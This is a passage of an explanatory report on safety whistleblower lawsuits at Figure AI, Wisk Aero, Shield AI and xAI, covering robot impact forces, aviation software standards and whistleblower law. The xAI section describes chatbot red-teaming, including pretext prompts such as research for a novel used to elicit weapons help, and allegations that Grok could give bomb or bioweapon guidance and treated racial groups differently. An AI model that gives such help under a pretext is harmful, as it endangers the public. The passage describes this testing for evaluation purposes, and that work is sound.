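In the model, the robot and the body part are two weights with a spring between them. In the derivation by Zanella and colleagues, the spring compresses until both weights move at the same speed, by which point it has absorbed an energy of ½μv². Setting that equal to F²/2k, the energy a spring stores under a force F, gives the formula.

Suppose a robot hand with an effective mass of 3 kg hits a head at 5 m/s. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO/TS 15066 constants for the skull: an effective mass of 4.4 kg, a stiffness of 150 N/mm (150,000 N/m) and a force limit of 130 N. DGUV lists the same stiffness and limit. The reduced mass is 3 × 4.4 ÷ 7.4, or 1.78 kg. Multiplying this by the stiffness in N/m and taking the square root gives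 517, and multiplying that by the speed gives a peak force of about 2,600 N, or 2.6 kilonewtons (kN).

That is twenty times the forehead limit, so the pain claim is plausible even for a fairly light arm. The same arm could move at only 0.25 m/s to stay within the limit, much slower than a person walks. A boxer's fist moves faster than 5 m/s, so if "super-human speed" was literally true, the F.02 may have hit harder than in this example.

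The effective mass of 3 kg is an assumption. ISO/TS 15066 allows engineers to estimate effective mass as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the load it carries, so 3 kg would fit an empty-handed arm with 6 kg of moving parts. With an effective mass of 15 kg, the force would rise only to about 3.6 kN, because the head is light and moves when hit. Speed matters more, since doubling it doubles the force.

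Unlike a head, a fixed instrument cannot move when struck, so the model treats it as a body part of unlimited mass. The same blow would then register about 3.4 kN. If Gruendel used a fixed instrument and did not correct for this, his reading could have overstated the force on a freely moving head by about 30 percent.

Engineers disagree about how cautious the model is. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limits "severely conservative", partly because the model estimates the effective mass as half the moving mass, which is usually too high. That criticism concerns ordinary operation, where the permitted forces are small. At 2.6 kN, the model's spring would compress by 17 mm, but in Behrens and Pliske's impacts with a narrow probe, the forehead never compressed by more than 4.9 mm. Once a blow flattens the scalp,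 the much stiffer bone takes the load, so the actual peak could be well above 2.6 kN.

### Can both claims be true?

If the F.02's force was twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice the force needed to fracture a skull, then the fracture force must be less than ten times the pain threshold. If the pain threshold is ISO's forehead limit, the fracture force is below 1.3 kN.

Most published fracture forces are higher. In 1968 Alan Nahum and colleagues, who had struck cadavers' heads with a flat impactor of about 6.5 square centimetres, proposed minimum fracture forces of about 4 kN for the forehead, 2 kN for the side of the skull and 1 kN for the cheekbone. In 1995 Narayan Yoganandan and colleagues, who used a rounded impactor, reported average fracture forces of 6.4 kN when they loaded the skull slowly and 11.9 kN when they struck it.

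The table multiplies several limits by twenty and compares half of each result with Nahum's lower thresholds.

| Limit used as the "threshold of pain" | Limit | Twenty times the limit | Half of that | Bones that break below that force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (ISO) | 65 N | 1.3 kN | 0.65 kN | None of the three |
| Temple, impact (Behrens and Pliske) | 80 N | 1.6 kN | 0.8 kN | None of the three |
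| Forehead (ISO) | 130 N | 2.6 kN | 1.3 kN | Cheekbone |
| Chest or hand, clamping (ISO) | 140 N | 2.8 kN | 1.4 kN | Cheekbone |
| Chest or hand, impact (ISO) | 280 N | 5.6 kN | 2.8 kN | Cheekbone, side of skull |
| Thigh, impact (ISO) | 440 N | 8.8 kN | 4.4 kN | All three |

If Gruendel used the forehead limit, his two claims conflict by a factor of about three for a blow to the forehead. They are consistent if he compared the robot's force with the impact limit for a hand or chest and then considered that force's effect on the side of a skull. In the worked example, the robot would need to strike at nearly 11 m/s to produce that force. With the thigh limit, both claims hold even for a blow to the forehead, but the robot would need to strike at 17 m/s. If Yoganandan's figure of 11.9 kN for fast blows is used, none of these limits is high enough to make the claims consistent.

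The contact area could also explain the difference. If "twenty times" referred to pressure, twenty times the forehead limit of 130 N per square centimetre is 2,600 N per square centimetre. That pressure, spread evenly over two square centimetres, gives a force of 5.2 kN, more than twice Nahum's threshold for the side of the skull. A narrow metal edge can break bone at a lower force than a flat impactor. The alleged gash in the refrigerator door suggests that part of the robot was hard and fairly sharp, though a thin steel door is very different from a skull.

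Gruendel may instead have corrected for the stiffness of bone. Force is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so a skull four times as stiff as the test spring would receive twice the recorded force, and a reading of 2.6 kN would correspond to 5.2 kN on the bone. This adjustment would be reasonable, but he would have to explain it, and his fracture estimate would depend heavily on the stiffness he chose.

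The duration of the contact makes less difference. ISO does not allow a higher limit for a brief blow to the head than for sustained contact, so the forehead calculation is the same for an impact. Clamping could make the skull claim easier to meet, because the skulls in Yoganandan's tests broke at lower forces under slow loading, but the robot would still have to exert almost 13 kN.

The "more than twice" in Gruendel's estimate is therefore the weaker part of his case, and Figure's experts would probably ask for the calculation behind it. Correcting it might not help the company much, because even 2.6 kN is above Nahum's threshold for the side of the skull, so a robot that hit that hard could fracture some people's skulls.

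### How Figure could answer

Figure has not publicly discussed the test. It could argue that its robots operated behind fences or in areas that staff had to leave. The contact limits would then matter little, as they do for a welding robot in a cage. But the alleged near miss at the refrigerator suggests that people worked within reach of the robots. Access records and video could show whether they did.

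The company could also say that he ran the F.02 in a development mode, faster than it would ever move at work. This would be a good answer if a reliable safety control enforced the lower speed. DGUV instructs testers to disregard any limit on speed or force that is not a designated safety function, or to assume the worst case. An ordinary software setting does not qualify, because the fault that makes a robot move violently may also disable the setting. If Figure's engineers stood near robots in development mode, they were exposed to that mode's forces regardless of how the customer's version behaved.

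Figure's lawyers might add that ISO didn't write these limits for humanoids. ISO restricts the specification to industrial robots, although it notes that the principles can be useful elsewhere, and it expects the force and pressure values to change in later editions. The objection is strong for a household robot but weaker for one on a car assembly line. It is also relevant only to whether Figure had to meet the limits. The force needed to fracture a skull doesn't depend on the kind of machine that hits it, and Gruendel's retaliation claim requires a reasonable belief, which he could have held even if his calculation was imperfect.

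### Standards for walking robots

Figure would be right to say that existing standards leave a gap. BSI, the British standards body, described the gap in a proposal for a new standard. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, similarly found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright without active balancing.

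Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safer, but a humanoid needs power to balance and may fall on someone nearby without it. Gruendel's demand for a certified emergency stop was therefore harder to meet than it would have been for an ordinary factory robot.

ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the drafting. That would put publication in about mid-2028. In June 2026 ISO listed the text as a committee draft, which national standards bodies comment on. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

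The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or limit its access. It could cover a humanoid in a car plant but would not cover the household robot that Adcock asked Gruendel about. For robots outside industry, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. A second part of the new standard, on installing these robots for particular jobs, is still to come.

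## Wisk Aero and Shield AI: lawsuits over autonomous aircraft

Aircraft software has had its own safety standard since the early 1980s, which humanoid robots still lack. Briahna O'Neill, a software manager at Wisk Aero, says she lost her job for reporting that the company was violating the aircraft software standard. Wisk, based in California, was developing an electric air taxi that takes off vertically and carries four passengers and no pilot. It fired her on March 31, 2025. On June 29, 2026, she sued Wisk and Boeing, its owner at the time, in Santa Clara County Superior Court.

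A month earlier, Jacob Miller had sued the military drone maker Shield AI in a federal court in Texas, also alleging retaliation for safety complaints. Texas law gives an employee like Miller far less protection than California law gives O'Neill.

### Twelve days at Wisk

O'Neill led software integration for the aircraft's vehicle management system (VMS), which controls its flight and navigation. AIN's *Wisk and Boeing Sued over eVTOL Software Safety Claims* gives the fullest account of her complaint. In 2024 her team began connecting its ground-control software to the VMS. She alleges that the VMS was "spaghetti code", so disorganized that engineers could hardly test or fix it. She also alleges that the team responsible for it, under senior director Steve Alwin, had done no unit testing (testing small pieces of code separately). By January 2025, according to the complaint, the VMS had about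 1,200 known defects, and her team's ground-control software had 12 to 15.

A defect ratio of 80 or 100 to one is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the two programs. Software that flies an aircraft may be much larger than software that supervises it from the ground, and engineers who look harder find more defects. Severity also matters more than the count. If three of the 1,200 defects could make the aircraft lose control, those three would matter far more than the rest.

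Wisk planned to fly its sixth-generation aircraft, the Gen 6, for the first time in May 2025. In December 2024 it put O'Neill in charge of integration testing, which checks whether the pieces of software work together. She proposed a timeline, but the chief technology officer, Jim Tighe, allegedly declined to authorize it. In March, Alwin told her that Wisk didn't have "the luxury of waiting another two weeks". Guillaume Beauchamp, the head of aircraft development, allegedly proposed hiring 100 engineers and running extra shifts through the weekend. O'Neill told a colleague that this amounted to squeezing months of work into one evening. She alleges that Alwin then decided that the team would test less.

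On March 19 O'Neill filed a report in Wisk's internal safety system, stating that the cuts violated DO-178C, the aviation software standard. By AIN's dates, she took her concerns to the head of safety two days later, and Wisk fired her ten days after that. The Next Web's *Boeing’s autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit over rushed software* (2026) describes two internal reports but says the dismissal came "weeks" after the second.

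The Gen 6 first flew in December 2025, seven months after the May deadline. The delay suggests the deadline was unrealistic with or without O'Neill's tests, but it doesn't show that defective software was the cause.

### How DO-178C works

RTCA, an American non-profit that writes aviation standards, published DO-178C in 2011. The standard lists the objectives developers must meet and the evidence they must keep, but lets them choose their programming methods.

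Before anyone writes code, engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst plausible outcome sets the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
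| C | Major: much less margin for safety, possibly injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | None |

Software that flies passengers with no pilot on board would almost certainly be Level A.

The developers then write requirements in layers. A high-level requirement might state that the aircraft must reduce power when a battery overheats. Low-level requirements specify the temperature, how often the software checks it and what the software does if the sensor stops responding. Programmers write code from the low-level requirements. At the higher safety levels, the developers must be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Tangled code makes this very difficult, because one passage may serve several purposes and nobody can be sure what a change will break.

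Testing follows the same layers. Low-level tests, which most programmers call unit tests, check small components. Software integration tests check that the components work together, and the last tests run the program on the aircraft's real computer. Testers must also feed the software abnormal inputs, such as an impossible temperature.

They then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose the software reduces power only if a battery is hot and the aircraft is not hovering. At Level A, the testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for this decision. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. If no test reached some of the code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong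 there.

Developers record each defect in a problem report and track what they did about it. O'Neill alleges that Wisk skipped root-cause analysis, the search for the original mistake behind a failure. Without it, a programmer may fix the symptom but leave the same mistake elsewhere in the program.

Neither of O'Neill's most striking allegations necessarily describes a breach of DO-178C. The standard doesn't forbid known defects during development, and even at certification a developer may leave some unresolved if it lists them and explains why the aircraft is still safe. It also doesn't always require separate unit tests, because integration tests can count instead if they cover the same requirements and code. Wisk could rely on that exception only if its integration tests were thorough, but O'Neill says it cut those tests.

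### Does the standard bind a prototype?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets its rules for certified aircraft. The Next Web calls the tests "FAA-required", which is roughly right for an air taxi that Wisk wants to sell rides in but doubtful for a research prototype. Companies usually fly prototypes under an experimental certificate, which doesn't require them to show that the aircraft meets the standards for certified ones. Instead, the FAA limits where and how prototypes may fly, to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft.

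Beauchamp told AIN in March 2026 that the Gen 6 prototypes were "company conforming", meaning Wisk built them without the additional oversight and documents the FAA expects of aircraft used for certification. Wisk could therefore argue that O'Neill reported a departure from an industry standard that did not yet apply. Section 1102.5 covers only suspected violations of the law, and DO-178C by itself is not law.

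O'Neill may not need to win that argument, because section 1102.5 requires only a reasonable belief that the company was breaking the law. She could argue that the FAA recognizes the standard, that Wisk intended to certify this aircraft, and that her colleagues treated the tests as mandatory. If Wisk committed in its own plans to follow DO-178C before the first flight, her belief would look even more reasonable. A separate federal rule forbids operating any aircraft, experimental or not, so carelessly that it endangers life or property, and she didn't have to cite that rule in her report.

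Her expertise could count against her. A court might forgive a mechanic for confusing a certification standard with a flight-test rule, but expect the manager in charge of integration testing to know the difference. The wording of her March 19 report will therefore matter, especially whether it described a danger during the first flight or only a problem for later certification.

O'Neill's other retaliation claim, under section 6310, requires that workers were at risk, whether or not DO-178C applied. No passenger would have been aboard the first flight, so the people nearest to the danger were probably Wisk's ground crew.

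The complaint describes two earlier incidents that make such a danger easier to imagine. In April 2022 a fifth-generation prototype called Cora nearly hit a hangar structure, and days later it ran off the runway after landing. In a report, Wisk's safety team allegedly blamed schedule pressure and poor coordination, and warned of a "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to breaking a rule because nothing terrible has happened yet. If the report exists, O'Neill can use it to show that other safety specialists at Wisk had reached a similar conclusion, though about a different aircraft three years earlier. The complaint also alleges that the City of Fremont shut a Wisk facility in 2025 over fire, earthquake and electrical hazards. This could support her claim under section 6310 only if she complained about the hazards before Wisk fired her.

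Wisk and Boeing have a possible defense that Figure AI lacks. In *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that federal aviation law barred a flight engineer's retaliation claims under California law, because they would have required a jury to decide questions about pilots' medical fitness that Congress had left to federal regulators. The court said its ruling did not bar every such claim. O'Neill can argue that her jury only has to decide what she reasonably believed and why Wisk fired her, not how much testing an air taxi needs. She also sued in state court, where Ninth Circuit decisions are persuasive but not binding.

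### Wisk's reasons and the discrimination claims

Her manager told her that she had created an environment that "hinders collaboration", along with "inefficiencies and program delays", according to the complaint as quoted in Electrek's *Lawsuit claims Boeing-backed Wisk rushed eVTOL software testing*. Wisk has declined to comment because the case is pending, and Boeing has also declined.

Wisk's stated reason for firing her, "program delays," is awkward because she wanted more tests. If the extra testing caused the delay, that reason is almost the same thing as her safety report. Wisk would do better to point to other delays, such as late work by her own team, and to complaints from colleagues that predate March 19. She could have been right about the software and still have been very hard to work with. Her legal complaint shows that she had been in open conflict with several senior managers,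 and their e-mails may support either side.

O'Neill also alleges sex discrimination, and retaliation connected with her pregnancy and her 2023 maternity leave. She says Wisk promoted a less-qualified male colleague ahead of her and delayed her own promotion for months. She compares her treatment with that of a male director who swore at the chief executive in 2022. Wisk allegedly encouraged him to get help with his anger and did not discipline him.

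That comparison could help with both parts of her case. If Wisk kept a man who swore at the chief executive, a jury may doubt that it would fire a woman for hindering collaboration. Wisk's lawyers will look for differences, such as a different decision-maker, or one outburst compared with months of friction. Under section 1102.5, her safety report only has to be a contributing factor in her dismissal, so she can argue that her sex also played a part.

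AVweb's *Former Wisk Manager Sues Over Alleged eVTOL Software Testing Issues* reports that the plaintiff is seeking damages. Press accounts of the complaint mention sections 1102.5 and 6310 but not section 98.6, which creates the 90-day presumption that the Figure plaintiff can use. Even without that presumption, the twelve-day gap is strong evidence for her claim.

### Boeing as a joint employer

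O'Neill has to show more than Boeing's ownership of Wisk to hold Boeing liable as her employer. California courts presume that a parent company does not employ its subsidiary's staff. A company can become a joint employer if it shares real control over someone's work, for example over hiring, firing, pay or daily instructions.

She alleges that Boeing had "significant control" over Wisk. According to the complaint, about a quarter of Wisk's workforce in July 2025 were Boeing employees "on loan", and several Boeing employees had authority over Wisk's staffing and technical direction. The July figure is from four months after her dismissal, though the proportion may have been similar in March. Evidence that a Boeing employee helped decide to fire her or to cut the tests would support her claim more strongly than the number of employees on loan.

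This question became more important when Boeing sold Wisk to Archer Aviation, another air taxi developer. The sale closed on December 1, 2026, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026). Because Archer bought the company itself, Wisk is still a defendant, now under Archer's ownership. If O'Neill proves that Boeing jointly employed her, the sale doesn't end Boeing's own liability. Brian Yutko, who was Wisk's chief executive when it fired her, now works for Boeing and represents it on Archer's board.

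AIN's *Archer To Acquire Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid from Boeing* (2026) reported in August that the purchase agreement barred Archer from abandoning the deal over a Gen 6 crash, failure or defect. The clause may interest O'Neill's lawyers because it shows that Archer agreed to carry the risk of bad news about the aircraft. But sellers of unfinished technology have good reason to want such a clause even if they know of no defect.

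The court had scheduled a case management conference for December 2, the day after the sale closed. At such a conference, the judge and the lawyers usually set the timetable for exchanging evidence, mediation and trial. As of December 5, 2026, no news outlet had reported the conference's outcome, or any ruling or settlement in the case.

### Miller's complaints at Shield AI

Miller managed product development at Shield AI, a San Diego company whose main aircraft is the V-BAT, a military drone that takes off and lands vertically. He sued the company and Trey Lindsey, its senior director of customer operations, on May 28, 2026, according to *Shield AI Worker Alleges Data Fraud, 'Sexual Violence' By Exec* (Brewer, 2026).

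Miller belonged to the company's Mishap Review Board, which oversees investigations of crashes, injuries and faulty products. He alleges in his complaint, as quoted by Claims Journal, that Shield AI removed him from the board "after his protected complaints on aircraft safety" and put him on "retaliatory administrative leave" in December 2025. Removal could be serious for a safety specialist because it would cut him off from the records he needed to check whether the company had fixed a problem. Whether it legally counts as retaliation depends partly on which law he sues under.

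It is less clear how his job ended. His lawyers told Claims Journal that he had left about a month before suing, but Reuters (2026) reported that he alleges Shield AI fired him. If he resigned, he may still be able to sue over the leave or argue that the company forced him out.

The most serious safety allegation concerns a flight in July 2025. According to the lawsuit, a pilot took his preteen child on an unauthorized flight and injured the child when he had to swerve to avoid an autonomous aircraft. Miller alleges that Shield AI refused to report the incident and promoted the pilot. Two people with knowledge of the flight separately told Reuters that two employees were in a small Cessna, with one employee's young son aboard, to test whether a V-BAT could detect and avoid other aircraft. They said the employees had to steer away when the V-BAT failed to detect the Cessna. Reuters did not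 report an injury or a failure to notify the authorities.

Whether the company had to report the flight may depend on how serious the injury was. Pilots generally don't have to report near-collisions to the FAA, but the operator of a civil aircraft must immediately notify federal accident investigators if someone aboard suffers a serious injury, which includes most broken bones but not a bruise. Even if the injury was minor, Miller could reasonably have believed that the company had to report it, depending on what he had heard about the child.

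Reuters also reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's internal fleet had crashed beyond repair in testing or training over 18 months. Shield AI did not comment on that figure. It said that customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025, and that mishaps are common for a drone of this kind. Both figures could be right, because companies deliberately take risks with test aircraft that customers avoid. Calculating a crash rate from either figure would require the hours flown. Still, losing about a quarter of a fleet is a large loss, which makes it easier to believe that an employee on the mishap board was worried.

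Miller's lawsuit also covers two other disputes. He accuses Lindsey of making sexually explicit and threatening comments to him and other staff, and offensive remarks about a gay colleague. He also says that in 2024 he audited his team's finances, found evidence of fraud by an employee and removed that person from the position, and that the employee then resigned. Lindsey and another senior official allegedly then tried to rehire the employee, who had accused Lindsey and other senior leaders of harassment and unethical conduct. Lindsey did not respond to either outlet's requests for comment. Shield AI told Reuters that Miller's claims "lack merit" and that it would defend itself vigorously.

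The harassment claims could help keep the safety claim out of arbitration. A 2022 federal law lets employees with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration even if they signed an arbitration agreement, and many courts have applied it to the whole lawsuit. But the additional claims also give Shield AI other explanations for what happened. A jury might decide that Miller lost his place on the board because of his quarrel with Lindsey, not his complaints about aircraft. How much that would hurt his case depends on the legal test for causation.

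### The narrow Texas rule

Texas also has at-will employment, and its Supreme Court has made only one small exception. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump the boat's bilges into the water. He had seen a notice on board saying this was illegal and had called the Coast Guard to check. The company said it had fired him for other reasons, including refusing to swab the deck. The court allowed him to sue, but he had to prove that he was fired solely for refusing to perform an illegal act that carries criminal penalties.

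The rule protects employees fired for refusing to break the law, but not those fired for reporting wrongdoing. In *Winters v. Houston Chronicle* (1990), the Texas Supreme Court declined to extend it to a newspaper employee who had told managers about suspected fraud by colleagues. In *Austin v. HealthTrust* (1998), the court again declined to create a general claim for private-sector whistleblowers, in a case brought by an emergency-room nurse who had reported a fellow nurse she suspected of working under the influence of drugs. The state's Whistleblower Act covers only public employees.

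O'Neill would probably have no claim under this rule if she had worked in Texas. She reported the test cuts, but nobody appears to have asked her to commit a crime. An engineer whose manager told her to falsify the test record of an aircraft part would have a much stronger claim, because that is a federal crime. Casady (2025) describes a Texas lawsuit that fits the rule more closely, in which two aerospace executives say their boss fired them for refusing to commit a $1 million "theft".

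Miller could try to fit his case into the rule if Shield AI ordered him to falsify data for the US military and he refused. Published accounts describe him as objecting and reporting, not as refusing an order. The sole-reason test would be another obstacle, because his own lawsuit suggests that the company also punished him for complaining about harassment. A second motive would weaken his case much less under a contributing-factor test.

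Miller lives in Texas, and Shield AI's San Diego headquarters is probably not enough to bring him under California employment law. California courts generally presume that the state's employment laws do not cover work done elsewhere. He would need to show that he spent a substantial part of his working time in California or that enough of the wrongdoing happened there.

### Two federal statutes

Federal law can fill much of this gap if the employee finds the right statute in time. The Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21) has protected airline workers since 2000. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 Max crashes, Congress extended it to workers at companies that hold certain FAA certificates for designing and building aircraft, and at those companies' contractors and suppliers.

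AIR21 protects employees who tell their employer or the federal government about an actual or alleged violation of an FAA order, regulation or standard, or of another federal aviation safety law. The word "standard" would help O'Neill, although Wisk could answer that DO-178C is RTCA's standard, not the FAA's. Wisk might also argue that it held no relevant certificate because the FAA had not yet approved its design. O'Neill could reply that Wisk was a supplier to Boeing, which holds many such certificates, or that Boeing was also her employer.

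An employee has 90 days to complain to OSHA under AIR21. O'Neill's 90 days ended on June 29, 2025, exactly a year before she sued, and press accounts of her case mention no such complaint. OSHA investigates first, and either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge in the Department of Labor. Appeals go to a review board in the department and then to a federal appeals court.

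Employees and companies both have trouble leaving the U.S. Department of Labor's process once an AIR21 case is in it, so an AIR21 claim never reaches a jury. A federal trial court rejected an attempt by the aircraft maker Bombardier to challenge a case before the department had finished with it, according to a department digest. In December 2025 the review board refused to hear an early appeal from a man who wanted his case against American Airlines sent back from the judge to OSHA, according to the department's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*.

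The other statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, protects employees of defense contractors who report gross mismanagement or waste on a Defense Department contract, a legal violation related to one, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who reports such a danger doesn't have to identify a broken rule, which would avoid the difficulty O'Neill faces over DO-178C. The employee can report to a manager whose job includes investigating misconduct.

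An employee has three years to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general. If the department rejects the complaint or fails to act within about seven months, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

| Law | What it protects | Role in the punishment | Where to start | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5, California | Reporting a suspected violation of law | Contributing factor | Court or Labor Commissioner | Three years in court |
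| *Sabine Pilot*, Texas | Refusing to commit a crime | Sole reason | Court | Two years |
| AIR21 | Reporting a suspected aviation safety violation | Contributing factor | OSHA | 90 days |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Reporting danger, or misconduct on a defense contract | Contributing factor | Defense Department inspector general | Three years |

The defense statute seems to fit some of Miller's allegations well. In a separate whistleblower complaint of May 2026, which Reuters reviewed, he accuses Shield AI of falsifying or deleting data in mishap reports to "create a falsely favorable narrative" about the V-BAT. He says the company used the altered data to help win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and with Greece, Japan, Norway, Taiwan and Ukraine. He also alleges that it told the Greek military a drone was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. Lying to the Navy to win a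 contract would clearly relate to a Defense Department contract, but lying to Greece might not, unless the American government had arranged the sale.

Some of Shield AI's military work may fall outside the statute's definition of a contract. Shield AI (2026) announced in October that the Navy had added $150 million to an "Other Transaction" agreement for its larger X-BAT drone. Congress created these agreements to free military research from most procurement rules, so a company could argue that they are neither contracts nor grants. That argument would be weaker if the complaint concerned V-BATs that the Navy was buying through ordinary procurement.

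Miller filed his May complaint with the Labor Department's administrative law judges, who hear cases under AIR21 and many other whistleblower laws. As far as is publicly known, he did not send it to the inspector general. Reuters did not name the law he used. AIR21 would fit a complaint about the near-collision, but he would have to show that the statute covers a maker of military drones. Neither Claims Journal nor Brewer names the statutes behind his federal lawsuit. As of December 5, 2026, no news outlet had reported a ruling in either case.

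## xAI: a lawsuit over safety testing of the Grok chatbot

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on the chatbot Grok at Elon Musk's company xAI, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 because he had warned that Grok treated racial groups differently and could help people make weapons. Unlike Wisk's former software manager, he had no specific standard to accuse his employer of violating. On June 9, 2026, he sued xAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February, in Santa Clara County Superior Court. He makes the same three claims as Figure's former safety chief and adds two more, for unfair competition and bad faith.

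### Seventeen months at xAI

The fullest account is the complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026). Kim had led a project at Scale AI, a data company, that helped teach AI systems to recognize harmful content. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built the platform on which thousands of workers later collected training data and graded Grok's answers. In December 2024 xAI promoted him, and he began reporting to co-founder Jimmy Ba.

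Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to test Grok properly and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions to do so. Ba allegedly called AI safety "useless" and said that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim says he kept raising the subject.

| Date | What Kim says he reported | To whom | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Safety work had too few resources | Ba; Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser | An opinion about budgets |
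| January 2025 | Grok could give usable guidance on bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba | A danger, not a violation |
| About June 2025 | Grok was biased | Ba | No law plainly forbids a biased chatbot |
| July 2025 | The weapons risk again, with proposed safeguards | Keiran Paster, who led a research team | Paster may have lacked authority to investigate |
| August 2025 | Written findings of racial discrimination | The legal department, Ba and others, later Musk | The complaint gives no test results |

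In July 2025 Kim moved to the safety team full time. He later told the New York City Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

On Friday, September 12, Kim briefed Musk on the bias project. Musk allegedly said that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or marking scheme, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba couldn't. Kim planned to present his safety work to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening Ba took him to an interview room, told him the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected, and Ba had Kim end the call. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason for the firing.

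The timing helps Kim, but Ba may have had a personal motive. An engineer he supervised was briefing Musk on model evaluation just as Musk was questioning whether Ba understood it. A jury could decide that Ba wanted to get rid of someone who made him look bad. Kim's reports of legal violations could still be a contributing factor if they were part of what made Ba look bad, but Kim has a weaker claim if Ba was only embarrassed about the rubric.

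Kim's main witness, Hendrycks, will also face questions about bias. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that announced Kim as its president the week before Kim sued, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

### What a chatbot test measures

To test a chatbot, engineers send it a list of prompts and grade the answers against a rubric. The result is a rate, such as three bad answers per 100 prompts.

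Testers looking for bias often write prompts in pairs that differ only in the group they mention. They might ask the chatbot to assess the same rental application twice, changing only the applicant's name. If it recommends rejecting 12 percent of applicants whose names are common in one group and 7 percent in another, the gap could easily be chance with 100 pairs but almost certainly isn't with 10,000. Political bias is harder to grade because somebody has to decide what a neutral answer would be.

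To test whether a chatbot will help with weapons, testers ask for help openly and then under a pretext, such as research for a novel. They count how often it refuses. They also assess whether its answers would help anyone, since it may confidently give a recipe that doesn't work. Testers can't make anthrax to check a recipe, so they use substitutes, such as asking the chatbot expert questions about laboratory problems or comparing novices who have the chatbot with novices who have only a search engine.

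Kim says he proposed stronger evaluations of biological risk, as well as training that would make Grok refuse dangerous questions. If such training makes a chatbot refuse too readily, it will also refuse legitimate questions from microbiology students, so careful testers count wrongful refusals too.

A robot arm that repeats a movement hits a measuring instrument with roughly the same force each time, but a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request and then answer the identical request a minute later. The measured failure rate also depends heavily on who wrote the prompts. Blunt requests might produce almost no failures, while prompts from someone who had spent a week looking for weak spots might produce failures 40 percent of the time in the same model, and both results would be correct. There is also no agreed maximum rate of bad answers comparable to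 ISO's 130-newton limit for a blow to the forehead.

If a chatbot gives no bad answers in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 300 trials without a bad answer, it could still fail as often as once in 100 attempts. At that rate, 50,000 similar requests a month would produce 500 bad answers.

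Kim alleges that the latest Grok model "systematically discriminated" against certain racial groups, but the complaint contains no rates, sample sizes or prompts. His August report may contain them, in which case it will be the best evidence of what he had reason to believe.

### Which law would Grok have broken?

When xAI fired Kim, no federal or California law clearly required a company to test a chatbot for these dangers before releasing it. California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, didn't take effect until the following January. Kim's lawyers therefore argue that Grok's answers, or xAI's description of Grok, could have violated other laws.

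The most specific law Kim's lawyers cite is a federal explosives statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p)(2)(B). It forbids giving a person information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence. In the complaint, the lawyers describe users whom xAI "knew or had reason to know" intended violence. But the statute requires actual knowledge, which is much harder to prove because a company with millions of users usually doesn't know what any one of them is planning.

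Kim's best answer is that users often tell a chatbot why they are asking. If Grok explained bomb-making to someone who had just described a target, xAI's servers would hold evidence of that person's intent. It is unclear whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed, but Kim does not need to settle that to have had a reasonable belief. He would still need some reason to think Grok was answering such people, beyond its ability to do so.

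The citation on AI and discrimination is section 11549.63 of California's Government Code. It closely matches Kim's concerns, mentioning both bias and bioterrorism. It says that AI systems "should" not discriminate and that new technology calls for "proactive guardrails", but it doesn't order companies to do anything. It is also part of a 2024 act that mainly concerns state agencies' own use of AI. A judge might accept it as evidence of public policy but doubt that a private company can violate it.

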